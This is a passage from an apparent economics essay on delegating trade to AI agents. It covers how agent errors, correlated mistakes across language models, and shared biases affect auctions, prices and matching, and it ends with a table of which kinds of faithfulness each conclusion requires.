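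An error of size e, up to 1/2, reduces the buyer's gain by e²/4 on average, so an error of 0.1 reduces it by only 4 per cent. A cap equal to her value would prevent every overpayment, much as budget caps limit a buyer's losses in the sale of inventions, but whoever set the cap would have to know her value.

If the seller's agent also underrates the seller's cost by 0.2, the total rises to 0.147, which is more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's maximum of 9/64 (about 0.141). This doesn't contradict their theorem, because the theorem assumes voluntary trade, and trade here is no longer voluntary in their sense. A buyer with a value of 0.4 loses 0.1 whenever her agent buys, and she would not send the agent if she knew this.

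Averaged over all values, each principal now expects 0.0735, more than with two faithful agents, because she gains more from the other agent's mistake than she loses from her own agent's. But she would expect 0.0875 if only her own agent were faithful, so she still has a reason to want a more faithful agent.

### What a dominant strategy spares the agent

An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't have to predict what others will do, because its best choice is the same whatever they do. But that choice depends on its principal's value, so the agent still has to know that value. If a painting is worth 100 to the principal but her agent thinks it is worth 120 to her, the agent will bid 120 in a second-price auction. If the highest rival bid is 115, she wins the painting and pays 115.

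Agents don't always find a dominant strategy, either. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 trials of an auction of this kind with each of two language models. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so only once, though its bids were usually close. The allocation was efficient in every trial with both models, so measuring efficiency alone would again have missed a difference in how the agents behaved. The difference may not have mattered much, since bidding slightly below the true value changes who wins only if a rival's bid falls between the two.

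When finding out the principal's value takes effort, the agent may again need to predict rivals' bids. Balcan and colleagues cite a result by Sandholm (2000) that even the second-price auction stops being incentive compatible when bidders have to spend effort to determine their own values. Suppose an object is equally likely to be worth 80 or 120 to a principal, and her agent can find out which by asking questions that take up time she values at 3. If the highest rival bid is 100, the answers let her buy only when the value is 120, which gains her 10 on average. If the highest rival bid is 50 or 150, the answers wouldn't change whether she should win, so the questions would waste her time. The agent therefore has to guess what rivals will bid to decide whether to ask.

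### Errors that many agents share

Hadfield and Koh give two conditions under which prices can stay accurate even when individual agents make mistakes. The market must be so large that each buyer has little effect on the price, and the agents' mistakes must be independent and average zero.

The posted-price calculation extends to a large market where the price adjusts until supply equals demand. Values and costs are again uniform between 0 and 1, and there are as many buyers as sellers. At a price p, a share p of the sellers want to sell. If the buyers' agents are faithful, a share 1 − p of the buyers want to buy, so the price is 1/2. If every buyer's agent overrates the good by 0.2, demand rises to 1.2 − p and the price rises to 0.6. The gains in the table are averages per buyer, or per pair of a buyer and a seller.

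| Errors of the buyers' agents | Price | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| +0.2 or −0.2, independent | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.23 |
| All +0.2 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| All −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.24 |

Independent errors cancel out in the price, but buyers still lose because some pay too much and others miss good purchases. If all the agents overrate the good, the buyers also bid up the price against one another. A principal loses 0.02 if only her agent makes this mistake, but each principal loses 0.065, more than half her gain, if every agent makes it. The total gain falls by only 4 per cent because most of what the buyers lose goes to the sellers.

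If all the agents underrate the good, the buyers do better than with faithful agents, because they end up holding out together for a low price without any agreement to do so. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which agents' distorted choices also lower prices enough to benefit consumers despite the mistakes. Principals can't count on this, since the direction of the error depends on how a developer trained the model.

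Whether agents' errors cancel depends on their correlation, ρ. If a single agent's error has variance σ², the average error of m agents has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). With 100 agents and independent errors, the average error is typically a tenth the size of one agent's error. With a correlation of 0.5, it is typically 71 per cent the size of one agent's error, and adding more agents hardly reduces it. Copies of one model that see the same product description tend to misjudge it in the same way, so the correlation between their errors may be close to 1.

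Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had developed them.

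*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models resemble one another, because the study measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. If two forecasters answered "50 per cent" to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

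*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than a chance baseline predicts, even if nothing else connects them. This matters for judging whether the models are too alike, but it matters less for prices, because if every agent overrates a product, its price rises whether the cause is shared training or a misleading description.

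Shopping agents share some biases but not others. On Allouah and colleagues' mock shopping page, GPT-4.1 preferred the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. These column preferences would partly cancel in a market where shoppers used all three models, but all three also preferred the top row, and that shared preference would not cancel. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved up from the bottom row could roughly double the price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may have other biases.

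In matching markets, shared errors can repeatedly hurt the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked them at random. But random ranking is a weak comparison, because accurate employers would also agree about who was unsuitable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites stronger theoretical support from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still produce worse results overall than noisier, independent judgements.

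### Conclusions that small failures overturn

Conclusions that depend on a tie, a threshold or unanimity can fail abruptly. The broker with two clients reduced the seller's revenue to zero just by choosing among bids that were equally good for the losing client. Neither client could have gained from a different bid, so a test that measured this gain would have found no error. Repudiation can also have an abrupt effect once the risk exceeds the seller's limit.

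Mechanisms that require unanimity tolerate especially little unfaithfulness. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz 2002) cites a result from Segal (1999) about takeovers. Suppose an investor's offer for a company takes effect only if all 1,000 shareholders accept, so each shareholder knows that the deal depends on her. If each shareholder's agent fails to respond one time in a hundred, the investor will receive all 1,000 responses less than once in 20,000 attempts. The investor has to drop the unanimity requirement, and then a single shareholder's answer hardly ever affects the outcome. Segal shows that even a small chance of failure makes the outcome inefficient when there are many shareholders.

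Eliaz asks how many faulty participants a mechanism can tolerate if nobody knows who they are or what they will do. He calls a set of strategies k-fault tolerant if each participant does best to follow her own strategy even when up to k of the others are faulty and may do anything, as long as the rest follow theirs. With k = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If it holds even when all the others may be faulty, each participant's strategy is dominant.

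Eliaz proves that a planner can secure the intended outcome when up to k of the n participants are faulty, provided that k is less than n/2 − 1 and the planner's goal meets two further conditions. This allows up to three faulty participants out of ten, or one out of five. Bilateral trade has too few participants for the theorem to apply. The theorem also assumes that participants know one another's preferences, which bidders in an auction usually don't.

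Large markets can tolerate some faulty agents without special design. *Fault tolerance in large games* shows that games with many players are resilient to some irrational players, although Nash equilibrium offers no such guarantee in general. In the large market above, one agent that misjudges a good does not move the price. But if six of ten participants use the same model and it misreads an unusual contract, six agents become faulty at once, which is more than Eliaz's theorem allows.

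### What each conclusion needs from an agent

The table shows which parts of faithfulness the main conclusions need, and whether they need the agent to have authority. "Enforced" means the mechanism's rules or the hardware provide that part. Keeping to a mandate mainly guards against failures of the other parts, and few conclusions need it.

| Conclusion | Knowledge | Loyalty | Competence | Mandate | Confidences | Authority |
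|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, unsubsidised trade gains at most 9/64 in the uniform case if principals know how their agents behave | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Honest reports to agents are optimal up to ε | Up to ε | Up to ε | Up to ε | No | Yes | Yes |
| At a posted price, principals get the best result available to them | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | No | Yes |
| In a second-price auction, principals get the best result available to them | Yes | Yes | Little | No | If the auctioneer may cheat | Yes |
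| Split-the-difference bargaining achieves 84% of the possible gain | Yes | Yes | A lot, including predictions | No | Yes | Yes |
| The ascending proxy auction ends in the core for reported preferences | No | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced | No | Enforced |
| Deferred acceptance gives a stable match for true preferences | Yes | Yes | Little | No | No | Yes |
| An inventor can safely disclose an idea to a buyer's agent | Yes | Yes | Within limits | A cap helps | Enforced | Enforced |
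| A tough agent gets its principal a better price | No | To her instructions | Some | Yes | No, the other side must see its limit | Yes, and she must not step in |
| Prices in a large market reflect what people want | On average | On average | On average | No | No | Yes |
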